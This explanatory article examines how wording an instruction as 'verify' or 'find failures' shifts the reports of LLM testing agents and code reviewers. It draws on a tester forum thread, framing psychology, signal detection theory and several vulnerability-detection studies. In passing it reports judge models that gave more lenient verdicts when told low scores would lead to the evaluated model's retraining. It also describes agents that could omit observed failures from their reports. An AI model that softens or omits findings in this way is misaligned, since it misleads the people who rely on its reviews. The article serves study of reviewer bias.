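# How "verify" and "search for failures" instructions change what LLM agents report

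## What is goal framing, and what have testers seen?

In work with AI agents, goal framing means stating a task's aim as either confirming success or finding failure, while the material under examination stays the same. For example, a person checking a website can ask an agent to confirm that the site works or to find where it fails. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools over several steps, such as opening pages, running code, and reading the results to choose what to do next. Some software testers have noticed that agents give very different accounts of the same site depending on which aim they are given.

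### The forum thread

One such account comes from a thread titled *Are you noticing AI bias in test creation versus finding bugs goals?* on the forum of Ministry of Testing, a community for software testers. The tester who opened it had been experimenting with Playwright, a tool that drives a web browser from code and that agents can operate. In the early experiments, an agent planned and then generated tests for a site. Often every test passed, and the tester began to wonder whether such tests had any value. The tester then told the planning agent to explore the same site and concentrate on finding bugs instead of creating tests, and it tended to find a number of them. When the tester asked for a quality score, the test-creation work started to earn 10/10, while the bug-finding work sometimes earned zero.

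In the next experiment, the tester gave both aims to a single agent. It had to assess a site's accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use it, and score the site against version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the usual technical standard. Every test the agent created passed, but it also listed possible problems under almost every criterion in the standard. The score was again 10 based on the tests and 0 based on the listed problems, so one agent with one set of tools can produce both scores. The tester did not describe how the agent arrived at either score, and it is hard to tell whether the tests and the list of problems were based on the same pages and results.

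When the tester went through the findings with a developer, many turned out to be mistaken in the context of that site, or so minor that filing tickets for them automatically would have wasted developers' time. The tester calls these "false negatives", but the usual term for reporting a fault where there is none is a false positive. A false negative is a real fault that the reviewer misses, which an all-passing suite might conceal. The minor findings are not strictly false positives either, because the flaws are real.

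The tester wondered whether this happens because AI systems have picked up a bias from two traditions of testing, one that tests to verify and one that tests to learn, but did not claim a clear conclusion. Someone who had seen a similar pattern replied that a model told to create tests often seems to favour checks that execute, stay stable and pass, while a model told to find bugs favours suspicion and observations. This person thought each instruction could produce false confidence, in opposite directions, and preferred to have agents collect evidence for a person to judge. A later post added that an AI system in charge of the testing might lean towards "happy paths", the routes through a site on which the user does everything as expected and nothing goes wrong.

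These are practitioners' working hypotheses, which nobody in the thread tested, and they rest on an informal observation. The tester gave no counts of tests, bugs or runs, and quoted neither the full prompts nor the scoring rule. Nobody had a list of the site's actual faults. LLM output also varies between runs, so without repeated runs some of the gap could be chance. A person checked the bug list for errors, but the thread mentions no matching search for faults that the passing suite had missed. The tester compared "create tests" with "find bugs", which differ in the product they call for (a set of scripts or a list of complaints) as well as in the attitude they ask the agent to take toward the site. An instruction to verify the site would have made a closer comparison. The thread gives good reason to ask whether framing changes what agents report, but it doesn't establish how often, by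 how much, or in which direction the error lies.

Other testers' accounts do not provide the missing evidence. EvilTester (2026) had an agent read the description of a planned change, review the code, use the application through Playwright in a test environment and report what it found. The author was surprised at how well this worked. The account covers only one instruction to look for defects, with no run under a different instruction for comparison.

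The wording of the instruction matters more when no person reads the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61%, and only AI reviewers for 59% of the rest. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found AI reviews on 8.8% of 2.8 million agent-written pull requests, but the number of AI-reviewed pull requests per quarter rose from about a hundred at the start of 2025 to about 80,000 by the third quarter.

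### Observation, report and score

A conventional browser test follows a fixed script of clicks, typed inputs, and checks on what the page shows. An agent works from a goal instead. Slack's *Agentic Testing*, an engineering article based on more than 200 agent-driven test workflows, describes the change as a move from validating a specific journey through the interface to validating whether a goal can be achieved. Because the agent chooses its own steps, the wording of the goal can affect the test at many points.

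Suppose an agent is using a site that sells train tickets. It makes a tool call, which is a single request to one of its tools, to fill in the booking form with a return date earlier than the departure date and press the button. The browser sends back a page with the words "Booking confirmed". This page is the observation. The report is what the agent then writes about it, perhaps "the form accepts impossible dates" or "the booking flow completes successfully". If the user wants a number, the agent also assigns a score, such as 4 out of 10.

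A change of instruction can alter what an agent tests, what it reports or how it scores the result, without altering the other two. An agent asked to confirm that booking works may never try reversed dates, so it has nothing to report about them. It may try them, receive a confirmation page and leave that out of its report. Or it may report the problem in full and still award 9 out of 10 because it considers the flaw small. A reader who sees only the score can't tell these cases apart.

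A verify instruction tells the agent to confirm that something works or meets a standard. A find-failures instruction tells it to look for faults, violations or bugs. A neutral instruction tells it to determine whether the thing is sound or faulty, without favouring either answer. The wording in the forum thread, "create tests", is similar to a verify instruction but not identical to it.

Measuring the quality of a report takes a set of items whose true condition somebody already knows. Suppose the ticket site has 20 features, and its owners know that 5 are faulty and 15 are sound. Recall is the share of the truly faulty items that the agent flags as faulty. The false positive rate is the share of the sound items that it flags. Precision is the share of the flagged items that are truly faulty. The following figures are invented, to show how the measures behave:

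| | Verify instruction | Find-failures instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty features flagged, of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Sound features flagged, of 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Recall | 20% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 20% |
| Precision | 100% (1 of 1) | 57% (4 of 7) |

The verify run raises no false alarms but misses four out of five faults. The find-failures run catches most of the faults but also sends developers to investigate three features that work, so neither column is simply better. A count of "bugs found", which is roughly what the forum thread offers, would show 1 against 7 and leave out both the missed faults and the false alarms.

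Precision also depends on how many faults there are to find. If the agent keeps its recall of 80% and its false positive rate of 20% on a better site, where only 5 of 100 features are faulty, it flags 4 faulty features and 19 sound ones, and its precision drops to 17%. A bug-finding agent on a fairly healthy site can produce mostly wasted tickets even when it distinguishes faulty features from sound ones reasonably well. This may be part of what the tester and the developer ran into, but the thread contains no figures that could confirm it.

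Developers of commercial reviewers plan for false positives. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to filter out false positives, and rank them by severity, while a person decides whether to approve the code. Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs the system on nearly every pull request of its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The company says its engineers marked less than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect, which is very different from the forum tester's experience. However, this is a vendor's figure for its own product, it depends on engineers marking bad findings, and it does not measure recall. Anthropic also calls the filtering step "verify", but in that step the agents verify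 a suspected bug, while the verify instructions described above ask an agent to verify the software.

### The term in psychology

The word "framing" comes from research on human judgment, where results on positive and negative wording were long hard to reconcile. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that researchers had defined framing differently and so had studied different processes. They distinguished risky choice framing, attribute framing and goal framing.

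Risky choice framing affects people's willingness to take a risk. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes the standard example, a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. One group of participants chooses between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 75% choose the certain option. Another group chooses between the same two programmes, but reads that 400 people will die under the first, and that the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. About 75% of this group choose the gamble.

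Attribute framing describes one property of something in positive or negative terms, with no gamble involved, and affects how people evaluate it. For example, the same ground beef can be described as 80% lean or 20% fat.

Goal framing, as Levin and his co-authors use the term, concerns how persuasive a message is. Hahn, a psychologist at Birkbeck, University of London, gives an example of two health campaign messages meant to get people to quit smoking. "If you quit smoking, you'll reduce your risk of lung cancer" presents the gain from quitting, and "If you don't quit smoking, you won't reduce your risk of lung cancer" presents the loss from not quitting. *Why it is good to communicate the bad*, a study of persuasive messages to consumers, lists four possible forms: gaining something by acting, avoiding a loss by acting, missing a gain by not acting, and suffering a loss by not acting.

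The term "goal framing" is used more loosely for agents than in psychology, where it refers to different reasons for doing the same thing. "Confirm that it works" and "find where it fails" call for different results. As in psychology, though, the material stays the same while the goal concerns either its good side or its bad side. These instructions also involve some attribute framing, because they describe the object as working or failing before the agent evaluates it.

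The psychological research is a poor guide to the size of any effect in agents, and it gives no reason to expect a swing from 10 to 0. Risky choice framing has held up across hundreds of studies, but for goal framing, Kühberger cites several meta-analyses that found very small and mostly insignificant effects, and he reports considerable doubt that the effect exists.

Language models react to framing in some settings. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the framing effect. They wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts that differed at a chosen point, gave the model each prompt separately and measured how much its answer changed. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models. However, the scenarios were management decisions with a fixed list of answers, and the models had no software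 to inspect or tools to use.

Kühberger also discusses political scientist James Druckman's distinction between equivalency framing and emphasis framing. In equivalency framing, the two descriptions state the same facts, as with the lean and fatty beef, so a consistent judge should respond to both alike. In emphasis framing, they draw attention to different considerations, such as when government help for the poor is presented as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. Researchers have not treated a change of answer between emphasis frames as irrational. An agent whose verdict changes between "verify" and "find failures" has made a mistake somewhere if the two instructions describe the same task, but it may have done what each instruction called for if they describe different tasks.

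## Are "verify that it works" and "find what is wrong" the same task?

In one respect, the two tasks are the same. The ticket site either accepts a return date earlier than the departure date or it doesn't, however the agent's instruction is worded. A reviewer who could check every behaviour of the site without error would find the same faults under both instructions. "Everything works" is true only if there are no faults, so a complete answer to one question also answers the other.

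But no reviewer can check everything. *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, Badgett and Sandler, 2012) describes a program of 10 to 20 statements, with a loop that can repeat up to 20 times, that has about 100 trillion possible paths. A tester who wrote, ran and checked one test every five minutes would need about a billion years to try them all. So a reviewer has to decide which behaviours to check, when to stop and what to say about doubtful results. The facts about the software don't settle these decisions, and the two instructions suggest different answers.

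Suppose the agent finds a page that loads slowly and can't tell whether the delay is a fault. Under a verify instruction, the natural default is to assume the page works unless something shows otherwise, so the agent may not mention the delay. Under a find-failures instruction, the agent should list the delay unless it finds evidence that the delay isn't a fault. Verification can end when the planned checks have passed, but a search for faults has no obvious end, because finding one fault doesn't rule out a second, and finding none may only mean that the agent hasn't looked hard enough. Passed checks also give a verifying agent a result to report, whereas an agent looking for faults needs a failed check to have a finding.

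The wording also hints that missing a fault is the worse error in a search for faults, and that raising groundless objections is the worse error in a verification. This is only a hint, since someone who asks an agent to verify a car's brake software presumably worries more about a missed fault than about a false alarm.

### Two goals of software testing

Writers on software testing disagreed about its goal long before AI agents could test software. Myers and his co-authors define testing as "executing a program with the intent of finding errors" and reject the idea that it should demonstrate that a program works. Their main argument is that people are goal-oriented, so a tester who wants to show that a program works will unconsciously choose test data that are unlikely to make it fail.

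The book's example is a program that reads the lengths of a triangle's three sides and reports the type of triangle. Testing it with 3, 4 and 5 will probably produce a correct answer, but testing it with 1, 2 and 3 may reveal that it accepts lengths that cannot form a triangle. The book gives 14 questions for judging a set of tests for this program, and reports that highly qualified programmers satisfy 7.8 of them on average.

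The goal can also affect how a tester reads a result. If nobody has written down the expected output in advance, the tester may accept a plausible but wrong output as correct, which Myers and colleagues attribute to "the eye seeing what it wants to see". The goal also affects which tests count as successful. Project managers usually call a test successful if it finds no error, but Myers and colleagues compare such a test to laboratory work that fails to explain why a patient feels ill. The comparison assumes that the patient is ill, which is reasonable for a whole program, since almost every program has errors, but much less so for a single form or button. Myers and colleagues base their claims about testers' psychology on experience and general reasoning, not on an experiment that gave testers different goals.

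Their advice still includes an argument that the two tasks are closer than they look. The best way to gain confidence in a claim that a program is perfect, they say, is to try to refute it. A good verification would then be a serious search for faults that found none.

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two goals of testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for defects to remove and picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures. In operational testing, the tester wants to know how reliable the software is, so the inputs follow the pattern of real use and the tester waits for failures to turn up. The paper uses mathematical models to compare how reliable a program is after each kind of testing, once every failure found has been repaired. Each approach did better in some cases. Debug testing can find more failures and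 still leave a less reliable program if users would almost never meet those failures. The forum tester and the developer complained similarly about the trivial findings on their list. A longer list from a find-failures run may therefore be weak evidence of whether a site is fit for use.

### Positive test strategy

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, use the term "positive test strategy" for people's tendency to test cases they expect to have the property of interest. They start from Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, in which participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and proposed other sets of three numbers to discover it. Someone who guessed "increasing by 2" would typically try sets such as 6, 8, 10, which fit both the guess and the actual rule, any increasing numbers. Only a set that broke the guess, such as 2, 4,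 7, could show that the guess was too narrow.

Psychologists had often treated this behaviour as a confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha pointed out that the same strategy works well when the guess is too broad. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a participant who guessed "numbers increasing by 2" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and learned from the "no" that the guess was wrong. A test is useful when it is likely to prove the tester wrong, and that depends partly on how common the property is. When the property is rare and the guess covers about the right number of cases, positive tests are more likely than negative ones to show that the guess is wrong.

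To apply their analysis to a website, suppose a site has 40 behaviours, 4 of them faulty, and an agent suspects 4 behaviours but is right about only 2. If the agent is looking for faults, a positive test checks one of the 4 suspects, and the result contradicts the agent's expectation half the time. If the agent is looking for behaviours that work, a positive test checks one of the 36 it expects to work, and the result contradicts its expectation in 2 cases out of 36, or less than 6%. Positive tests are much more informative when the agent is looking for faults, because faults are rare.

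However, an agent that checks only the items it suspects will never discover the two faults it didn't suspect. Klayman and Ha therefore say that the choice of tests should also depend on which error matters more. A personnel director who is afraid of hiring incompetent people should look for failures among the applicants judged competent. With a serious infectious disease, it makes more sense to re-examine people who tested negative.

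They also describe a later version of Wason's experiment that comes close to goal framing. Instead of answering yes or no, the experimenters called each set of numbers "DAX" if it fit the original rule and "MED" if it didn't, so the logic of the task stayed the same. Because the negative cases now had their own name, participants treated MED as a second rule to discover, ran positive tests of both rules, and did much better.

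Software testers show the same tendency. In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), participants with different levels of expertise tended to test only what the specification said the software should do. Greater expertise and a more complete specification only partly reduced this tendency. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) found it in every condition studied, and in some cases it was stronger when the program contained errors. Recordings of testers talking aloud as they worked supported the idea that testers take their hypotheses from the specification.

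An instruction such as "confirm that booking works" resembles a very short specification, so an agent with the same habit might test little beyond successful bookings. These experiments can't confirm that analogy, because they studied people and varied expertise, specifications and the presence of errors, but not the goal of the testing. They show what testers tend to do by default, but not how much an instruction to find failures would change that.

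### When to report a doubtful item

Whatever an agent checks, some results will remain doubtful. Whether it should flag them depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an item is faulty, given the evidence. Let C_fa be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. If the agent flags the item, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. If it says nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

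P(fault | evidence) > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

where P(fault | evidence) is p written out in full.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging an item is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose an item has a 0.3 probability of being faulty and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. Flagging the item has an expected loss of 0.7 in both cases. Not flagging it has an expected loss of 0.3 when the errors are equally bad and 2.7 when a miss is nine times as bad. The agent should therefore leave the item out in the first case and report it in the second. Two reviewers who agree about the evidence can both be right to give opposite verdicts if a miss is worse for one than for the other.

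Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of this threshold and notes that it can be best to act as if the less probable possibility were true, such as by refusing a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also shows that the threshold drops to 0 when false alarms carry no penalty, so the best policy is to flag everything, and rises to 1 when misses carry no penalty, so the best policy is to flag nothing. An agent would drift towards these extremes if it took "find bugs" to mean that only the bugs count, or "verify" to mean that only the passes count. If the instruction doesn't specify either penalty, the agent has to guess both from the wording.

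### Threshold and sensitivity

A reviewer that lowers its threshold for reporting a fault will find more faults and also raise more false alarms. The number of faults found therefore can't show whether the reviewer has become better at telling faulty items from sound ones or is just more likely to report a fault.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain it with a picture that carries over to code review. Each item seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who flags it if the suspicion exceeds some threshold. Faulty items seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The reporting threshold, written c, is measured from the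 neutral point at which an item is equally typical of both groups. The formulas are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here H is recall and F is the false positive rate. The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means the reviewer can't tell faulty items from sound ones. In Stanislaw and Todorov's main example, a recall of about 0.93 and a false positive rate of about 0.31 give a d' of 2. The reviewer is biased towards flagging items if c is negative, and against it if c is positive.

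The following invented results come from two runs on the same 100 faulty and 100 sound items:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (H) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (F) | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Precision | 52% | 51% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.19 | −0.77 |

Run B finds 20 more faults than run A, but it also flags 21 more sound items, and its d' is almost the same. The runs differ almost entirely in their threshold for flagging an item. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, with recall and false positives moving by nearly equal amounts while precision stayed flat.

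Instructions can have this effect on people too. Stanislaw and Todorov cite an analysis of jury decisions in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also describe radiologists who learned that they disagreed over the same X-rays partly because they used different thresholds. In response, the radiologists first examined every image with a low threshold, then re-examined the positive ones with a high threshold.

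The value of d' is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. Checking this requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts. Small samples are another problem. In the previous section's table of ticket-site results, the verify run flagged 1 of 5 faulty features and none of the 15 sound ones, and d' can't be calculated usefully because z(0) is infinite. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* gives the conventional remedy of replacing a rate of 0 with 1/N, or 1/15 here. This makes d' about 0.66 for the verify run, against 1.68 for the find-failures run, so the second instruction seems to have improved the agent's judgment. But a true false positive rate of 1 in 200 could also produce no false alarms among 15 features, and would put the verify run at 1.73. Twenty features are therefore too few to tell whether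 the agent's judgment improved.

### How one site can score both 12/12 and 0

A score depends on what the agent counts as well as on what it believes, so the forum tester's scores of 10 and 0 may be compatible, even though they seem contradictory. The site in the earlier example has 40 behaviours, 4 of them faulty. The example uses faulty behaviours instead of faults because "fault" is hard to define, as Frankl and colleagues point out. In practice, a fault is whatever the programmers changed to stop a failure, and two teams might change the same program differently.

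An agent picks 12 of the 40 behaviours at random and writes a correct test for each. It misses all four faulty behaviours if they happen to be among the 28 it left out, and the probability of that is

(28/40) × (27/39) × (26/38) × (25/37) ≈ 0.22

More than one run in five would therefore give 12/12, even though every test is right and the agent has no preference for tests that pass. A perfect score is some evidence against a site with 8 faulty behaviours, where its probability would be only about 0.04, but it is weak evidence against a site with 4. It is weaker still if the agent doesn't choose its tests at random. If the agent draws its 12 tests from the 20 most common behaviours, and only one of those is faulty, the probability of a perfect score rises to 0.40.

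Another agent examines all 40 behaviours and scores the site against ten criteria, each covering four behaviours. A criterion fails if the agent suspects any problem under it. If the four faulty behaviours fall under four different criteria, even a perfect reviewer will give the site 6/10. Suppose the agent has good reason to treat a miss as nine times worse than a false alarm, and so lists every behaviour with a probability of being faulty above 0.1. One doubtful behaviour under each of the other six criteria then brings the score down to 0/10.

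The site is the same in both cases, and 36 of its 40 behaviours work. The first score is the share of tests that passed, and the second is the share of criteria that raised no suspicion. Neither estimates the share of behaviours that work, which is 90%. The example shows that scores this far apart are possible without any bias in the agent's judgment, but it can't explain the forum tester's scores because nobody knows how that agent calculated them.

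### What an instruction may change

An instruction may properly change the agent's search plan (what it checks and when it stops). It may also change the reporting threshold if it states or implies how serious each kind of error is.

The choice of instruction should not change the record of what the agent observed. If the ticket site showed "Booking confirmed" after the agent entered a return date before the departure date, that page belongs in the record under either instruction. The instruction also should not change the probability that the agent states on the same evidence. An agent that puts the chance of a fault at 0.3 should give that figure in both cases, even if it flags the item in only one. Elkan similarly recommends that the machine-learning methods in the 2001 paper estimate probabilities from the data as they are before taking the costs of errors into account.

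The condition "on the same evidence" matters because two agents with different search plans will see different pages and can reasonably end up with different probabilities. An agent that never tried reversed dates can still report 12/12, provided the report makes clear that it checked 12 behaviours out of 40. The agent would be at fault if it saw the same confirmation page under both instructions and thought the page much more likely to indicate a bug under one of them.

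There is an exception when the instruction is itself evidence. A developer who writes "find the bug in this form" may know that there is one. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability when the base rate (here, the share of behaviours that are faulty) changes. Suppose an agent assumes that 10% of behaviours are faulty, and evidence about one of them raises its estimate of the probability that it is faulty to 0.3. If the instruction gave the agent good reason to believe that half were faulty, the same evidence would justify an estimate of about 0.79.

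A change that large would be legitimate if the developer chose the words because of something they knew about the form, but a mistake if they paste the same prompt into every review or if an experimenter picked the instruction by coin toss. The agent often can't tell which is true, but it can state the base rate it assumed so that a reader who knows better can correct the estimate.

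## How far does the wording move a verdict on the same code?

The closest controlled test of the two instructions comes from Shahriar and colleagues, who gave eight language models the same pieces of code with different instructions. They already knew whether each piece was vulnerable, meaning it had a fault an attacker could exploit, and recorded whether each model called it vulnerable. Because the code never changed, any consistent change in the verdicts had to come from the words around it.

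### The experiment

The main material was the paired test set of PrimeVul, a larger dataset of C and C++ code. The test set contains 435 vulnerable functions (short units of a program) and 435 benign counterparts. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) explains that each counterpart is the same function after its developers fixed it. A reviewer who understands the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one, even though the two may differ by only a few lines. A second dataset, CleanVul, supplied 1,242 vulnerable functions in Java and 970 in Python. It has no benign code, so it can be used to measure recall but not the false positive rate.

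Each prompt cast the model as a security reviewer, gave it an instruction and showed it one function. The verify instruction was to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines". The find-failures instruction was to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". A neutral prompt asked the model to identify whether the code was safe or vulnerable. The answer always had the same four parts: vulnerable or not, a line number, a confidence level, and an explanation of at most ten words.

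Shahriar and colleagues also tried three other kinds of cue, each in two variants. The framing cue described the consequences of a right or wrong verdict. The author cue presented the code's author as an expert or a beginner, and the earlier-result cue reported that a previous check had passed or failed the code. With eight models, this made 48 combinations.

### Results for each model

All eight models flagged more code when they had to identify violations. The table gives the results for C and C++, with recall in per cent. Each gap is the find-failures figure minus the verify figure, in percentage points.

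| Model | Recall, neutral | Recall, verify | Recall, find failures | Recall gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91.26 | 81.80 | 96.77 | 14.97 | 10.57 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.18 | 38.39 | 68.05 | 29.66 | 25.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.64 | 42.89 | 64.89 | 22.00 | 19.70 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.31 | 45.14 | 75.52 | 30.38 | 30.40 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.59 | 66.20 | 92.18 | 25.98 | 15.30 |
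| GPT 5.2 | 90.09 | 82.72 | 94.21 | 11.49 | 13.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.10 | 75.52 | 92.41 | 16.89 | 23.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.71 | 91.16 | 96.72 | 5.56 | 7.60 |
| Mean | 68.99 | 65.48 | 85.09 | 19.62 | 18.30 |

(The paper prints GPT 5.2's neutral recall as both 90.09 and 93.79. The lower figure fits the paper's averages.)

Changing the instruction led Qwen3 Coder Next to catch about 132 more of the 435 vulnerable functions and wrongly flag about 132 more of the 435 benign ones. The mean gap was somewhat smaller in the other languages, at about 17 points in Java and 12 in Python, partly because some models had little room to improve. LLaMA 4 already caught 95% of the vulnerable Python functions under the verify instruction.

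Compared with the neutral prompt, the find-failures instruction ("identify potential violations") raised recall by 16.11 points on average, and the verify instruction lowered it by 3.51. Most of the gap between the two instructions therefore came from extra flagging under the find-failures instruction. The verify instruction didn't make every model more lenient than the neutral prompt did. Mistral's recall dropped by 15 points, but DeepSeek's rose by 10, Qwen's by 6 and Claude's by 2. DeepSeek's false positive rate also rose, from 28% to 45%.

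One possible reason is that the neutral prompt concerns vulnerabilities, while the other two concern secure coding guidelines. Code can break a guideline without being exploitable, so a model prompted with guidelines may flag more code whether it is told to verify the code or to find failures. This complicates comparisons with the neutral prompt, but not the comparison between the other two prompts.

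### Statements about consequences

The prompts about consequences produced a larger gap, 25.15 points on average. One began with the statement that correctly identifying safe code keeps development moving and avoids delays from false alarms. The other began with a warning that a missed vulnerability can lead to a serious security breach. The neutral question followed in both.

The warning barely changed average recall, which stayed within a quarter of a point of neutral. The statement about false alarms lowered recall by 25.38 points. LLaMA 3.3 detected 52% of the vulnerable functions under the neutral prompt but only 11% when told that false alarms cause delays. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with the danger of a breach, whereas keeping development on schedule is a new consideration that favours a verdict of "safe".

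This suppression could be rational, since a higher reporting threshold is justified when false alarms do enough harm. But missing almost nine vulnerabilities in ten would be justified only under an assumption such as a delay being worse than a breach, and the prompt didn't include that assumption.

Outside software, *Context Over Content* describes a related effect in LLM judges, which are models that grade other models' output. The experiment kept 1,520 responses fixed and varied one sentence about the verdict's consequences. Across 18,240 judgments, three judge models gave more lenient verdicts when told that low scores would have consequences for the evaluated model, such as retraining.

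### More flags without better judgment

Shahriar and colleagues' central finding is that, across all 48 combinations of model, cue and variant, a change in recall came with an almost equal change in the false positive rate. A line fitted through the 48 points has a slope of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073), and the correlation is 0.965. They compare the cues to a volume knob, which makes a model more or less willing to flag code but no better at telling which code is vulnerable.

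Compared with the neutral wording, cues raised recall by more than they raised the false positive rate in only 14 of the 48 combinations, all of them with open-source models. Under the find-failures instruction, only LLaMA 3.3 gained more in recall than in false positive rate, with a difference of 1.24 points. Gemini did worst, as its recall rose by 5 points and its false positive rate by about 14.

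Precision stayed close to 0.5 throughout, which is about what random flagging would achieve, because half of the C and C++ functions are vulnerable. Most of the models could barely tell the vulnerable and benign versions of a function apart under any instruction. For Qwen, d' works out to about 0.02 under both the verify and the find-failures instructions, while the threshold c moves from 0.13 to −0.68. Mistral and LLaMA 4 flagged benign functions more often than vulnerable ones under both instructions.

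This limits what the slope can show, because if a model can't tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones, any change in how readily it flags code will move both rates together. The experiment is good evidence that a find-failures instruction did not give these models the ability to tell them apart. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who already can, because a different instruction might improve or worsen their judgment.

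Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern with safe and unsafe requests. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, and counted a refusal as a flag. Average d' was 2.46 under prompts that favoured answering and 2.25 under prompts that demanded evidence, well above the 0 expected from guessing. After other factors were accounted for, the type of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in the threshold, but only 8% of the remaining variation in d'.

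All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritised refusing than under prompts that prioritised answering. This is unsurprising, because those prompts almost state the desired response. The small change in d' is more informative because it suggests that the volume-knob pattern is more than a by-product of a dataset on which the models could only guess. However, refusing a request is different from reporting a fault in code.

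A model's threshold can move even when the instruction stays the same. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three models to check solutions to mathematical problems. In some runs, the conversation already included an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. The false alarm rate was then 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length, and it fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The threshold also moved in all 15. Mazaheri and Mazaheri detected no change in d', but they note that their test for d' was only half as sensitive as their test for the threshold.

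Mazaheri and Mazaheri also considered two other models but rejected them because they failed a preliminary test of whether explicit framing changes a model's false-alarm rate at all. The results therefore describe only models chosen because they react to framing, and some other models seem to react very little.

Wording also improved detection in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which compared three prompts for a judge model that looked for errors in chains of reasoning. Replacing a generic prompt with one based on a taxonomy of errors raised the detection of omissions by 48 points without increasing false positives. A third prompt, which directed the judge to look for missing premises, added 11 points, but it raised false positives on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at detecting other errors. So explaining what counts as an error can make a reviewer more accurate,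 but pressing it to find one particular error can mostly make it flag more.

### The explanations behind changed verdicts

A model that switches from "safe" to "vulnerable" on faulty code gets credit for a correct detection, even if it has found the wrong fault. Shahriar and colleagues read the model's short explanations to see how often this happened. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under the neutral prompt and when the supposed author was a junior developer, but vulnerable when the supposed author was a principal security engineer. It identified the real fault in two of the nine cases and part of it in two more, and was clearly wrong in the other five.

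In one case, the code assumed that certain names were unique without checking the input, so duplicate names could crash the program. GPT first described the logic as safe. When the prompt attributed the code to the expert, GPT called it vulnerable but blamed a memory fault that did not exist.

The paper reports incorrect explanations from all the models but gives counts only for one model, with the authorship cue. The counts therefore don't show how often the find-failures instruction led to correct verdicts for wrong reasons. If this happened often, the recall figures in the table overstate how many faults a developer could fix from the reports.

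Similar totals can also hide changes in individual verdicts. In the same comparison of authors, Claude changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable functions. It flagged 12 of them only when the supposed author was the junior developer and 15 only when it was the expert, so its recall barely moved. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) found that harmless changes in security terminology could alter the type of vulnerability a model named, or the lines it flagged, in the same code, which a comparison of overall rates alone would also miss.

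### Faults that need reasoning

Shahriar and colleagues sorted the 14 most common types of vulnerability into two groups. Some have recognisable surface patterns, such as writing data past the end of a block of memory. Others, such as a possible division by zero, require the reviewer to follow values or events through the program. Two of the authors sorted the types independently and agreed on 13.

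Recall was higher with the find-failures instruction than with the verify instruction, by an average of 23.23 points for faults that need reasoning and 18.00 points for faults with surface patterns. The paper attributes the difference to a ceiling effect. Under the neutral prompt, four of the models already caught about 91% of the pattern faults, against 79% of the reasoning faults, so the find-failures instruction had more room to improve recall on reasoning faults. It raised recall by 11.16 points for reasoning faults and 4.24 points for pattern faults.

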